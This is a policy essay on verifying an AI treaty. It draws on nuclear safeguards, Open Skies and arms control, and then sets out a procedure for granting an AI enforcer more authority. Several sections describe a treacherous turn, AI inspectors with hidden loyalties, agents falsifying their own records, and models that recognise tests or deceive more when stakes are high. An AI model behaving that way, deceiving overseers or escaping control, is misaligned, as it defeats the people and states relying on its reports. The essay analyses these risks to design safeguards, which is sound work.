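Inspectors may not need most of this technology if they have enough access. In *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, Choussat and Khoja (2026) propose that the United States and China place inspectors inside each other's leading AI companies. The inspectors could question staff, examine hardware and read internal messages, code and computing records. Choussat and Khoja note that most AI companies already record much of this information. They argue that the loss of secrecy would be modest because states can already steal trade secrets through hackers and insiders. They add that American and Russian inspectors counted warheads at each other's bases without waiting for perfect technology.

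Daley's analysis suggests why states might refuse. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Inspections gave reassurance but also opportunities for spying. The two sides had other disagreements, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the ones that required intrusive inspection. AI companies pose a similar problem, because one cluster of chips may serve customers, intelligence agencies and the armed forces. An inspector checking a training run there could also learn how quickly a state can mobilise its computing power and where its bottlenecks are. A state that fears this will restrict access, which leaves its rivals less certain and leads them to demand more access.

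Choussat and Khoja are probably right that human inspectors could start work sooner than a confidential AI, at least in companies that do little secret government work. Their point about stolen trade secrets is less persuasive for military computing, which states guard more closely. Their inspectors might still use AI, either a company's own agents or trusted outside systems, to search the company's files for possible violations. Daley warns that the analysis used to find a forbidden training run can also be used to draw strategic conclusions from harmless data. An AI that searched a company's files freely and reported whatever looked interesting would expose more secrets than any human inspector. Using AI therefore makes disclosure less risky only if its answers are narrow and the inspected state can check what information leaves the building.

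## How inspectors gained authority, from Open Skies to nuclear safeguards

Plans that start an AI on narrow checks assume that states will trust it with more once it has done those checks well. We can test that assumption against two long-running schemes for human inspectors. Open Skies let rivals photograph each other's territory from the air, and under nuclear safeguards an international agency counts nuclear material.

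### Flights over a rival's territory

At a summit in Geneva in July 1955, President Dwight Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union give each other "a complete blueprint of our military establishments" and allow photography from the air, so that each could see the other was not preparing a surprise attack. The Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, preferred control posts at ports and railway junctions. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Open Skies Treaty at a Glance*, Moscow rejected the flights because it thought the United States would use them for extensive spying. A year later, American U-2 spy planes began crossing Soviet territory without permission.

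President George H. W. Bush revived the idea in May 1989. NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact began negotiating nine months later, and states signed the Treaty on Open Skies in March 1992. The treaty entered into force in January 2002, more than 46 years after Eisenhower's offer. The end of the Cold War probably did more to change Moscow's position than any record of successful inspection.

Under the Open Skies Treaty, a state that wanted to fly over another had to give at least 72 hours' notice before arriving. The host had 24 hours to reply and could insist that the visitors use the host's aircraft. The visitors handed over a flight plan at least a day before take-off, and the host had four hours to review it. The host could ask for changes only for safety or logistical reasons, because the treaty let no state declare any territory off limits.

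Each state had to accept a yearly quota of flights that depended loosely on its size. The United States had a quota of 42, Russia and Belarus shared another 42, and Portugal had two. No state could make more flights than it had to accept, or claim more than half of another state's quota.

The parties also limited what the visitors could see. Before an aircraft could fly, they examined its sensors to confirm that the pictures would be no sharper than the treaty allowed. The permitted images were sharp enough to identify artillery, fighter aircraft and armoured vehicles. Officials from both states could fly in the same aircraft, which researchers quoted by The Moscow Times (2021) considered unique. The host received a copy of everything the visitors recorded, and every other party could buy the images, which mattered most to states without reconnaissance satellites.

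Daley wants AI monitoring to have a similar property, which he calls filterability. The inspected party should be able to verify what inspectors collected, what they kept and what they passed on. Open Skies worked well for verifying what inspectors collected, but problems with what they passed on later contributed to the treaty's breakdown.

By 2019 the Open Skies parties had flown more than 1,500 missions, but the inspectors' authority had hardly grown. From the treaty's fourth year, the parties could agree to use infrared and radar sensors as well as cameras. Two decades after the treaty entered into force, they were still using only cameras and video, according to Graef's *The withdrawal of Russia from the Treaty on Open Skies*.

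Countries lost some of their access under the Open Skies Treaty. The Congressional Research Service's *The Open Skies Treaty* (2021) lists American complaints that Russia had restricted flights over Kaliningrad, over Moscow and along its border with Georgia's breakaway regions. Georgia refused to support any quota plan that included a Russian flight over its territory, which interrupted the treaty's flights, according to the Berlin research group BITS (2018). The United States flew a routine mission over Russia in February 2019, the first since 2017, according to NTI's *Treaty on Open Skies*.

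The United States announced in May 2020 that it would withdraw from the Open Skies Treaty, citing Russian violations, and left that November. Russia then asked the remaining parties to promise in writing that they would not give Washington images of Russia and would not block flights over American bases in Europe. Sixteen European states rejected this ultimatum but remained willing to talk, and Russia left in December 2021. Graef estimates that almost a third of all flights had gone over Russia and Belarus. The 32 remaining states could no longer fly over the United States or Russia, the two countries the scheme was originally meant to reassure.

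Leaving was also much easier than returning. Either country could leave six months after giving notice, but an American president who wanted to rejoin would have needed the support of two thirds of the Senate or a legally doubtful way to avoid the vote. The US Air Force decided to retire its two observation aircraft within months of the withdrawal.

### From single reactors to whole countries

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, had broad inspection powers but few places to use them. Its Statute gives inspectors access at all times to places, data and people, but only where a state has accepted the agency's safeguards. Member governments agreed on the first detailed rules in 1961, for small reactors, and extended them to large reactors in 1964. A revised system followed in 1965, set out in a document numbered INFCIRC/66. By 1968 it also covered plants that make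 reactor fuel or extract plutonium from used fuel.

The agency applied these rules one facility at a time. If a country bought a reactor abroad, the seller could insist on inspections of that reactor and its fuel, but the country could still run an uninspected reactor nearby.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, closed this gap for countries that joined without nuclear weapons. They promised not to acquire any and to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. In return, the treaty promised them access to peaceful nuclear technology and committed the nuclear powers to negotiate on disarmament. In 1971, the agency's Board of Governors, a committee of member states, approved the terms for these comprehensive safeguards agreements in a document called INFCIRC/153. The negotiators could build on methods from earlier work at single reactors, but the wider authority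 came from a political bargain.

Industrial countries such as West Germany and Japan worried that inspectors would disrupt their plants and learn commercial secrets, so the new rules confined routine inspections to agreed points in facilities that a state had declared. The agency could request a "special inspection" elsewhere, but for the next two decades it did not use this power to look for a secret site.

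### How the accounts work

Under a comprehensive agreement, a state reports how much nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors examine the records, take measurements, and use cameras and seals to detect unreported movements. For each plant, they compare the amount that should be there with the amount they find:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 200 kilograms of plutonium, receives 1,000 and ships 900. It should have 300 kilograms left. If inspectors find 292, 8 kilograms are missing.

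The agency defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount of nuclear material from which a state might be able to make a bomb. For plutonium, this is eight kilograms. For uranium, the agency counts only uranium-235, the type of atom that sustains a chain reaction and whose share rises with enrichment. The agency also sets timeliness goals for how quickly it should detect the diversion of a significant quantity, based on how long a state would need to turn the material into a weapon.

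| Material | Significant quantity | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | One month |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg | Three months |
| Fresh uranium enriched to 20% or more | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |

Accounting alone may not meet these goals at a large plant. In the example, the year's measurement errors might have a standard deviation of 10 kilograms, or 1 per cent of what the plant received. If inspectors accept a false alarm in one year out of 20, they can raise an alarm only when more than about 16 kilograms seem to be missing. They would then detect the diversion of 8 kilograms only about 20 per cent of the time. More frequent measurements would help against a sudden diversion but much less against a slow one, so cameras and seals are as important as accounting.

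### Iraq and the search for undeclared sites

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969, and its comprehensive safeguards agreement took effect in 1972. Inspectors regularly checked its declared material at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and reported no diversion. Meanwhile, Iraq was working on ways to enrich uranium for a bomb, both in other buildings at Tuwaitha and at secret sites elsewhere. The inspectors' accounts of nuclear material did not reveal this work because they covered only what Iraq had declared.

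Inspectors uncovered the programme after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. Under the ceasefire terms, the United Nations Security Council required Iraq to let inspectors go almost anywhere. In June 1991 they photographed lorries removing enrichment equipment from a site, and Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. Iraq accepted these unusually intrusive inspections because it had lost the war and its enemies could resume the attack.

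Baker (2023) concludes in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that Iraq's near success drove governments to greatly strengthen safeguards. In 1992 the Board confirmed that the agency could demand special inspections at undeclared sites. The following year the agency began a reform named Programme 93+2 because it was supposed to take two years. The Board approved the result, the model Additional Protocol (INFCIRC/540), in May 1997, six years after the Gulf War and 40 years after the Statute entered into force.

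States that accept the protocol must also declare uranium mines, enrichment research that uses no nuclear material, and factories that make parts for enrichment machines. Inspectors can visit any place on a nuclear site with 24 hours' notice, or sometimes two hours if they are already there. They can also take dust samples to check for traces of secret work. The host may cover sensitive equipment as long as inspectors can still answer their question.

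More than 130 states have brought such a protocol into force, but each was free to refuse. Even with the protocol, the agency needs help finding secret sites. Baker explains that national intelligence agencies volunteer tips about possible sites, which inspectors then investigate. An AI with only the declared records would need the same help.

Baker finds no known major failure of the strengthened system, or of the strongest systems for limiting American and Russian missiles and detecting nuclear tests. But states are known to have attempted at most a few serious violations under any of them. If there were three attempts, a system that detects only half of all violations would still have a one in eight chance of catching them all. Undiscovered violations would not count against the record either.

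### North Korea exposed the limits of detection

The agency can expose a violation but has little power to end it. Governments have never given it the power to force its way into a site or impose its own sanctions. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) explains that the agency's Board can refer a state to the Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorise military action. Under the Statute, the Board can also withdraw technical help and recommend that the General Conference, in which all member states vote, suspend a state's membership rights.

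North Korea tested this arrangement soon after the discoveries in Iraq. It had joined the NPT in 1985 but did not let inspectors start work until 1992. It declared that it had separated plutonium only once, producing about 90 grams. The inspectors' samples suggested it had done so several times, so it might have had much more. American satellite images also showed two sites that appeared to hold undeclared nuclear waste.

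In February 1993 the agency demanded a special inspection of the two sites. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the NPT. The Board referred the case to the Security Council on 1 April. In May the Council called on North Korea to cooperate but imposed no sanctions.

North Korea suspended its withdrawal a day before it would have taken effect. In a deal with the United States the following year, it froze its plutonium production, with inspectors monitoring the freeze, in exchange for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. The deal postponed the disputed inspections and collapsed in 2002. North Korea then expelled the inspectors, announced its final withdrawal in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006. The agency had detected the false declaration more than 13 years before that test, so better detection would have made little difference without governments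 able and willing to act on it.

### Iran and the loss of access

An Iranian opposition group exposed secret nuclear work in Iran in 2002. The Board reported the country to the Security Council in 2006, and the Council imposed several rounds of sanctions. In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and extensive monitoring in exchange for relief from those sanctions.

Wasil and colleagues recount that the United States left this deal in 2018 and restored its own sanctions, although the agency was still reporting that Iran complied. Iran then reduced its compliance step by step, and in February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol. The inspectors had done their job well, but they lost authority because the political agreement their access depended on had broken down.

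On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. The finding concerned Iran's failure to explain traces of uranium at undeclared sites, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States soon joined in. Iran suspended cooperation with the agency. The IAEA (2025) reported that by November 2025 inspectors had returned to many facilities that the attacks had not damaged. A second war began in February 2026.

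Inspectors had even less access by November 2026. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, reports that the only inspections in the previous quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant. Before the 2025 attacks, the agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent. At 60 per cent, that amount contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The agency aims to detect the diversion of one such quantity within a month, but it had been unable to verify this stock for 17 months.

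A lack of access does not prove cheating. In its report of 13 November, quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*, the agency concluded only that it could not rule out diversion. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) describes an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared on 12 June 2025. Inspectors were due to visit the plant the next day, when the attacks began, and the agency still does not know the plant's exact location.

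The Board referred Iran to the Security Council on 9 September 2026, 15 months after finding it in breach. It had deferred this step three times before, according to an opinion article, ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026). The referral passed by 23 votes to three, with eight abstentions. Russia and China voted against it, and either can veto action by the Council. Action is therefore unlikely, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

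Iran's president has said his country would accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement. Tserkovny (2026), in *Парламент Ирана готов срочно оформить выход страны из Договора о нераспространении*, reports that members of Iran's parliament have registered bills to leave the NPT. On 29 November, Iran's nuclear chief argued that the agency could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn attacks on the sites, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026). The four Western powers reply that no technical obstacle prevents a visit. Whether or not Iran's argument is sound, a government whose declared facilities have been bombed has less reason to declare new ones. The agency now proposes "incremental steps" to restore the access it once had.

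### What made authority grow

The table compares these changes with inspections of American and Soviet, later Russian, missiles.

| Period | Change in inspectors' authority | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1961–1968 | From small reactors to fuel plants | Growth of the nuclear industry and trade |
| 1971 | All nuclear material in a country | Bargain in the NPT |
| 1987–1991 | From intermediate-range to long-range missiles | Better relations, with a recent precedent |
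| 1991–1997 | Wider declarations and access to find secret work | Failure in Iraq |
| 2002–2019 | Little change under Open Skies | No agreement on wider use, despite 1,500 flights |
| 2011 | No permanent inspectors at missile factories | Probably cost and greater trust |

Trust earned through inspection is not the main cause in any row, though it may have helped in the first and third. In the last row, it may even have reduced inspectors' authority, since two states that trust each other more may decide they need less inspection. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) stationed American and Soviet inspectors permanently at certain missile facilities. Its successor, New START, relied on periodic visits and data exchanges. Wasil and colleagues suggest that expense and greater trust between the two countries may explain the change.

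New START also ended for reasons unrelated to the inspectors' work. Russia halted inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation in February 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine. Both countries said they would stay within the treaty's limits, but neither could send inspectors to check. The treaty expired in February 2026.

Baker draws a more hopeful lesson, pointing out that all the strongest nuclear verification systems followed weaker ones. He recommends that states build a limited system for AI early, with flexible powers and methods that can expand quickly once governments want more. A small system would also let them learn, while the stakes are low, whether inspections really cost too much or reveal too many secrets.

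His observation about the strongest systems is true, but it leaves out the weak systems that stayed weak. The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975 and still has no formal inspection process. Wasil and colleagues note that defectors exposed a large secret Soviet weapons programme. That failure was as serious as the one in Iraq, but it did not lead to an inspectorate. The United States rejected one proposed verification method partly to protect companies' secrets.

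The difference may be that the Iraqi failure embarrassed an agency that already had staff, laboratories and agreements with most countries. Governments could repair the agency by giving its inspectors more access, whereas in biology they would have had to create an agency first. Biological weapons work is also harder to distinguish from ordinary industry. The comparison supports Baker's advice to build something early, but it also suggests that a small system may stay small until a crisis or political bargain gives states a reason to expand it.

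### Where an AI inspector differs

An AI that audited only declared data centres could repeat the mistake made in Iraq, because even perfect records of every declared chip would not reveal a hidden cluster. States could reduce this risk by agreeing from the outset how the inspector, or people acting on its reports, may investigate an undeclared site.

The nuclear record also suggests that states could bear the expense and exposure of such access. Baker notes that nearly all states have disclosed where their nuclear energy facilities are, and that the superpowers told each other the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. His rough estimates put the direct cost of inspecting large AI data centres at or below what states accepted for nuclear safeguards. But those estimates depend on secure chip-checking methods that engineers are still developing, and he acknowledges that states may tolerate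 less intrusion while they treat AI as a lower priority.

Nuclear inspectors also work with a more stable threshold. The agency can keep using 8 kilograms of plutonium because the physics of a bomb does not change. A cap on computing would have to fall as algorithms improve, perhaps every few years or even months. Daley adds that some models gain new abilities by computing for longer when they answer, which involves no new training run for inspectors to detect. Inspectors may recover missing plutonium, but they could never be sure of recovering every copy of a model.

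Giving inspectors more access made sense after Iraq because they had missed the programme when they had no right to look for it. An AI inspector might instead miss a violation because the violator deceived it or because it has a hidden loyalty. More access would then make matters worse, and outsiders might be unable to distinguish such a failure from one caused by too little access. Even a good record may not carry over, since wider duties might require a more capable model that behaves differently from the one that earned the trust.

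Governments can also still keep human inspectors out. North Korea and Iran have done so to hide what their rivals most wanted to know, but this power also protects a state from an inspector that turns out to be biased or dangerous. An AI that no state could exclude would remove this obstacle to inspection, but states would lose that protection.

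## Deciding when a record justifies more authority

Human inspectors rarely gained more authority by doing good work under Open Skies or nuclear safeguards. If states want an AI's record to justify giving it more authority, they need to agree in advance on what the AI must achieve and what authority it will then receive. Otherwise each state will be tempted to judge the record by whether it liked the latest ruling.

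### A procedure for promotion

Suppose an AI has spent a year flagging suspicious data centres for human inspectors, and the parties are considering letting it shut sites down. They first have to define the new power narrowly, for example as switching off one declared site for up to 24 hours. "Enforcing the cap" would be too vague, since it could mean anything from issuing a warning to destroying chips.

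Next, the parties estimate the worst loss that one misuse of the power could cause. The estimate has to cover everything the AI would be able to do, including what the rules forbid. If the switch that turns off one site could turn off every site in the country, the estimate should include the loss of all of them.

They then agree on how many cases the AI must decide, who will check them, and what counts as a failure. Agreeing on this before the trial begins keeps a hostile state from raising the standard later and keeps the builder from explaining failures away. Neither the builder nor the AI should keep the record. In the Hugging Face incident, agents falsified some of their own records.

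People appointed by the parties make the decision, and both rivals have to agree to it. The new power expires on a fixed date unless they renew it. If it expires, the AI goes back to flagging sites.

### How much a clean record proves

Drug companies face a similar problem when a trial finds no case of a suspected side effect. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that regulators require these companies to estimate the highest plausible risk with the "rule of three".

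Suppose an AI has decided n independent cases without a failure, and its chance of failing was p each time. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that would still produce one 5 per cent of the time is the solution of:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. After 300 clean cases, the parties can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 1 per cent.

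Let B be the benefit of having the AI make a decision and L the loss if it gets that decision wrong. A cautious state delegates only if:

(3/n) × L < B

The tolerable loss is therefore n/3 times the benefit, or 100 times the benefit after 300 clean cases. The table applies the rule to four powers, using invented figures for the losses.

| Power | Worst loss, as a multiple of the benefit | Clean cases needed | Time at 300 cases a year |
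|---|---|---|---|
| Send human inspectors to a site | 10 | 30 | Five weeks |
| Issue rulings that people review before they take effect | 100 | 300 | One year |
| Switch off one site for a day | 1,000 | 3,000 | Ten years |
| Disable sites throughout a country | 10,000 | 30,000 | A century |

On these figures, the AI in the example has earned the right to issue rulings but is nine years short of switching anything off.

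The same calculation applies to self-driving cars. American drivers cause about one death per 100 million miles. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, report that a type of car would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that it is no worse than human drivers. If engineers were already 90 per cent confident that the car was a hundred times safer than human drivers, 69 million miles would be enough. Nobody yet has comparable grounds for prior confidence in an AI enforcer.

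A record can also look clean because reviewers missed the AI's errors. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a trial that reports no harm to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for it. If reviewers catch only one in five errors, 300 apparently clean cases show only that the failure rate is below about 5 per cent, and the tolerable loss falls from 100 times the benefit to 20 times.

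The mix of cases also matters. If only three of the 300 sites were breaking the treaty and the AI caught all three, it might still miss up to 63 per cent of breaches. The other 297 cases are evidence only that it rarely makes false accusations. The cases also have to be independent. If the 300 consist of 30 groups of ten nearly identical sites, they may provide little more evidence than 30 independent cases would.

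### Taking a record into a new job

The parties would also like to count the AI's work in its old job towards the new one. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) calculates how far this is justified for a self-driving car that has driven safely in winter and will now drive in summer. In the example, assessors are 90 per cent confident that summer is no more dangerous, partly because difficult conditions make up 9 per cent of situations in summer and 14 per cent in winter. Even so, 1,000 failure-free winter situations replace only about 120 summer ones, and adding more winter driving eventually stops helping.

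The method gives credit for old evidence because the assessors have reason to think the new conditions are no worse. Promotion makes conditions worse, since an AI that gains the power to switch off a data centre faces harder decisions and has more opportunity to do harm. The parties should therefore expect to start a nearly new record at each level of authority. Replacing the model has a similar effect. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) treats a new version of a car's software as the same kind of problem as a move to a new city, because in both cases assessors have to work out how many more clean miles they need.

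The AI can build a record for the new role before it gets the authority, by stating what it would do in each case while people make the actual decision. This trial is safe and takes few resources. But nothing happens if the AI says it would switch off the wrong site, so the trial cannot show how the AI behaves when its decisions have consequences.

### The treacherous turn

The rule of three assumes that the chance of failure stays the same from case to case. A system that behaves well only until it has enough power violates that assumption, but its record is perfect until then. The best-known version of this argument is in *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines* (Bostrom, 2014), an excerpt from his book *Superintelligence*, which calls the change in behavior the "treacherous turn".

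He imagines that automated cars and weapons have fewer accidents as they become more intelligent, and people conclude that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then test a much more capable system in confinement, see it behave well, and release it, with disastrous results. The accident statistics were correct, but they came from systems too weak to gain anything by betrayal.

The wiki page *Treacherous Turn* describes the threshold as the point at which an AI can take what it wants by force and resist being shut down. Until then, cooperating may serve its aims better. In most versions of the argument, the AI reaches this threshold by becoming more capable, but an enforcer could reach it just by being given more authority.

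An AI can betray its overseers without having planned to from the start. Bostrom gives the example of a system whose goal is to make its sponsor happy. It does useful work for years, until it becomes clever enough to see that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. Similarly, an AI trained to minimise recorded breaches might inspect diligently until it gained control of the sensors and could delete the records. Bostrom adds that an AI might even malfunction deliberately, in a way that led engineers to trust its successor too much, so a record of faults found and repaired can also mislead people.

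*Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* applies the point to any repeated dealings with rising stakes. Most agents would prefer to be honest while the stakes are low, whatever they intend to do later. A commenter on the essay objects that if early honesty were such weak evidence, fewer deceivers would bother with it, which would make it stronger evidence until the two effects balanced. This objection works when honesty requires giving up something valuable. But a misaligned AI loses almost nothing by reporting power readings accurately for ten years, so it has little reason to stop.

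The possibility of a treacherous turn puts a ceiling on the tolerable loss. Let m be the chance that the system will betray the parties the first time it has the power to do serious harm. The condition for delegating becomes roughly:

(3/n + m) × L < B

If m is 1 per cent, the tolerable loss after 300 clean cases is 50 times the benefit, half the earlier figure. After 30,000 clean cases it is 99 times the benefit, and it can never exceed 100 times, because good behaviour at low stakes does not reduce m. Granting a power that could cause a loss of 10,000 times the benefit would require m to be below one in 10,000, which the parties would have to establish by other means.

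When Bostrom published the argument, he had no AI systems capable of such behaviour to study. Researchers have since shown that models can often recognise tests, and that they behave differently as the stakes change, though not always worse. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) found that models' attitudes to risk were inconsistent across financial bets of different sizes, and warns that a trial with $1,000 may not predict how a model would handle someone's retirement savings. An enforcer ought to be more careful with a power station than with a warning letter, but even desirable changes like this make a record at low stakes a poor guide to behaviour at high stakes.

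*Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) had language models play games in which they could cooperate or defect, with penalties at 0.1, 1 or 10 times the ordinary level. The models defected most when penalties were smallest, and raising penalties above the ordinary level made little difference. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) examined how stakes relate to deception in Llama-3.3-70B, an older open-weight model. Higher stakes went with more deception in two sets of tests, but in another the model seemed more likely to report violations of wider scope. The paper calls these results "still very unclear".

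These experiments support the claim that a model's conduct at one level of stakes may not carry over to another, which is enough to undermine the case for promoting it on its record alone. However, none of them involved a model that waited until it had more power before misbehaving, and they do not help estimate m.

The problem is worse when copies of one model monitor many sites. If one model monitors 1,000 sites, a new type of chip that causes an error at one site will probably cause errors at all of them. Losing 20 data centres on the same morning could do far more than 20 times the harm of losing one, because the government that owns them may think a war has begun. The worst loss in the formula should therefore be the loss from every copy failing at once, and similar models from different companies may need to count as copies too.

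### Evidence and limits beyond the record

Even when treachery is not a concern, engineers do not rely on clean records alone if failure would be catastrophic. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) reports that aircraft safety specialists concluded in the 1990s that some of their confidence had to come from sources other than observed safe operation.

Planted violations are the easiest evidence to add. Inspectors could arrange 300 fake breaches, with the cooperation of the states that own the sites, and see how many the AI reports. If it found them all, they could be 95 per cent confident that it misses fewer than 1 per cent of breaches of that kind, compared with 63 per cent in the earlier example. They could also give the AI apparent opportunities for betrayal, such as a chance to switch off a rival's site unobserved. Because the AI may recognise such tests, a pass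 would be much weaker evidence than a failure.

Evidence from inside the model might show whether a planted opportunity fooled it. Researchers have trained activation probes, which are simple detectors that read a model's internal signals, to recognise high-stakes situations. The enforcer's good conduct would count for more if such a probe showed that it treated the opportunity as real and important. But even if the probe worked on that model, detecting high stakes would not show that the enforcer's intentions were honest.

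Caps on stakes are useful even if all the tests fail, because they limit L directly. The parties could let the AI switch off only one site at a time, for six hours, and require a human decision before it acts again. Another comment on *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* suggests letting many small interactions decide important outcomes instead of a few large ones. Something outside the AI's control has to enforce the cap, perhaps the chip licences that Petrie and colleagues propose. But a cap low enough to make betrayal tolerable may be too low to stop a great power determined to cheat.

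The parties could also rotate the job among systems that different teams have built independently. No system would stay in charge for long, and each new one could recheck its predecessor's work. However, simple rotation divides the record. If three systems share 300 cases equally, each has only 100, and the upper bound on its failure rate rises from 1 to 3 per cent. The parties can avoid this by having all three judge every case while only the system on duty acts. A treacherous system might still wait for its turn to betray the parties, so rotation works best with a cap on what a system can do in any one turn.

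### Expiry and appeal

A promotion can be a mistake even after careful assessment. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) cites the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as examples of how badly costly safety approvals can go wrong. Giving each promotion an expiry date limits how long a mistaken one stays in force.

An example from aviation may help in choosing the date. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) notes that a new type of aircraft might make only about a thousand test flights, although a successful type will make tens of millions of flights in service. It argues that regulators initially need confidence only in the first six months of service, when few of the aircraft are flying. Safe operation in those months then supports confidence in the next six, when the fleet is larger.

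In 2022, Bishop and his co-authors turned this reasoning into a formula. They combine the assessors' prior confidence that a system has no dangerous faults with its clean record, and assume the worst about everything else. This gives a "confidence horizon", the amount of future operation that the system will probably complete without a mishap. The table applies their results to an AI with 300 clean cases that decides 300 a year, where the parties want 95 per cent confidence.

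| Prior confidence that the AI has no dangerous faults | Further cases before expiry | Time before expiry |
|---|---|---|
| 92% | 1,500 | Five years |
| 82% | 300 | One year |
| 50% | 60 | Ten weeks |
| 7% | 12 | Two weeks |

A builder and a suspicious rival could therefore study the same record and reasonably want very different expiry dates. The treaty would probably have to use the rival's date, which gives the builder a reason to allow more inspection. The horizon also shortens in calendar time if the AI takes on more sites. Bishop and colleagues found that a five-year horizon shrinks to less than a year and a half when a fleet of cars grows at a steady rate from nothing.

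These figures assume that neither the system nor its work changes, so the authority should also lapse when the developer updates the model or a new generation of chips arrives. They also don't account for a treacherous turn. In Bishop and colleagues' model, a single mishap destroys confidence in future operation. A treaty could likewise return the AI to its previous level of authority after any serious error. The repaired system would then count as a new version and have to qualify for more authority again.

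Automatic expiry, like a divided key, stops one state from keeping a biased enforcer in power, but it also lets a state under investigation escape by refusing to renew the enforcer's authority. The parties could reduce this risk by extending that authority for cases already open, under the same caps, and letting it lapse for everything else.

Appeals protect states between renewals of the AI's authority. *Treaty-Following AI* considers special arbitral or adjudicatory bodies for disputes about how AI agents should interpret a treaty. For an enforcer, a human panel could hear an appeal within, say, 72 hours, and the penalty would not take effect until the panel decided. If the delay would let a forbidden training run finish, the AI could pause the run but not damage the chips or erase the model. The panel must be able to check the evidence without relying on the AI that made the accusation.

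Successful appeals should count as failures in the AI's record. But only states that the AI accuses will appeal, so appeals reveal false accusations and not missed breaches. The parties would still need random site inspections to find missed breaches.

### When refusing promotion is the mistake

If the treacherous turn argument applied without limits, no record of good conduct would justify giving an AI more authority. Danaher's *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* compares the argument to sceptical theism, which holds that people cannot infer from apparently pointless suffering that it really is pointless, since God may have reasons beyond human understanding. Bostrom similarly argues that people cannot infer an AI's good intentions from its apparently good conduct. Danaher thinks this may either show that Bostrom's position is absurd or give people a further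 reason to fear advanced AI.

The argument applies only to systems that can plan far ahead and recognise when oversight has ended. A program that adds up power readings for a treaty can do neither. The argument also matters less where people can reverse whatever the AI does.

Refusing to give an AI more authority can also do harm, because human inspectors make mistakes too. If a human panel got 4 per cent of its rulings wrong, it would make 12 wrong rulings in a year of 300 cases. An AI with a clean record over 300 cases would probably make no more than three in the same year. If there were also a 1 per cent chance that the AI was treacherous and would issue 100 corrupt rulings before people stopped it, that would add one wrong ruling on average. The AI's total would then be at most four, so keeping the human panel would mean at least eight more wrong rulings a year.

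If the same AI could disable a whole country's data centres, and the parties considered misuse of that power as bad as 10,000 wrong rulings, the 1 per cent chance of treachery would carry the same expected harm as 100 wrong rulings. The parties should then refuse the AI that power but still let it issue rulings that people can overturn.

Comparing the AI with human inspectors requires an accurate estimate of the inspectors' error rate. Inspectors should face the same planted violations as the AI, without knowing which cases are planted. When the two disagree about a real site, the parties should look for further evidence before deciding who was wrong. If they automatically count each disagreement as an AI error, an AI that is more accurate than the inspectors will never qualify for more authority.

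## How WTO members delegated dispute settlement and then disabled it

States that give an AI the power to issue rulings will have to accept some rulings against themselves. In 1995 the members of the World Trade Organization (WTO), which now number 166, agreed to accept such rulings from human judges, and for more than two decades they mostly kept to the agreement. Then the United States blocked appointments to the appeal court. The court has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019, so a government that loses a case can escape the ruling by appealing it.

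### From a veto to automatic rulings

Before 1995, governments took trade disputes to panels under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which had governed most world trade since 1948. GATT members decided by consensus, so an accused government could stop a panel from starting, and a losing government could stop the members from adopting the panel's report, which was not binding until they did. Even so, GATT members resolved about four in five disputes, which suggests that a judge's opinion can be useful even to governments that are free to reject it.

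The United States wanted rulings that losers could not block. Other governments wanted the United States to stop imposing tariffs on its own judgement, as it did under Section 301 of its Trade Act of 1974. The WTO's Dispute Settlement Understanding met both demands. Members promised to bring their complaints to the WTO, and they reversed the consensus rule, so they now adopt a ruling unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it.

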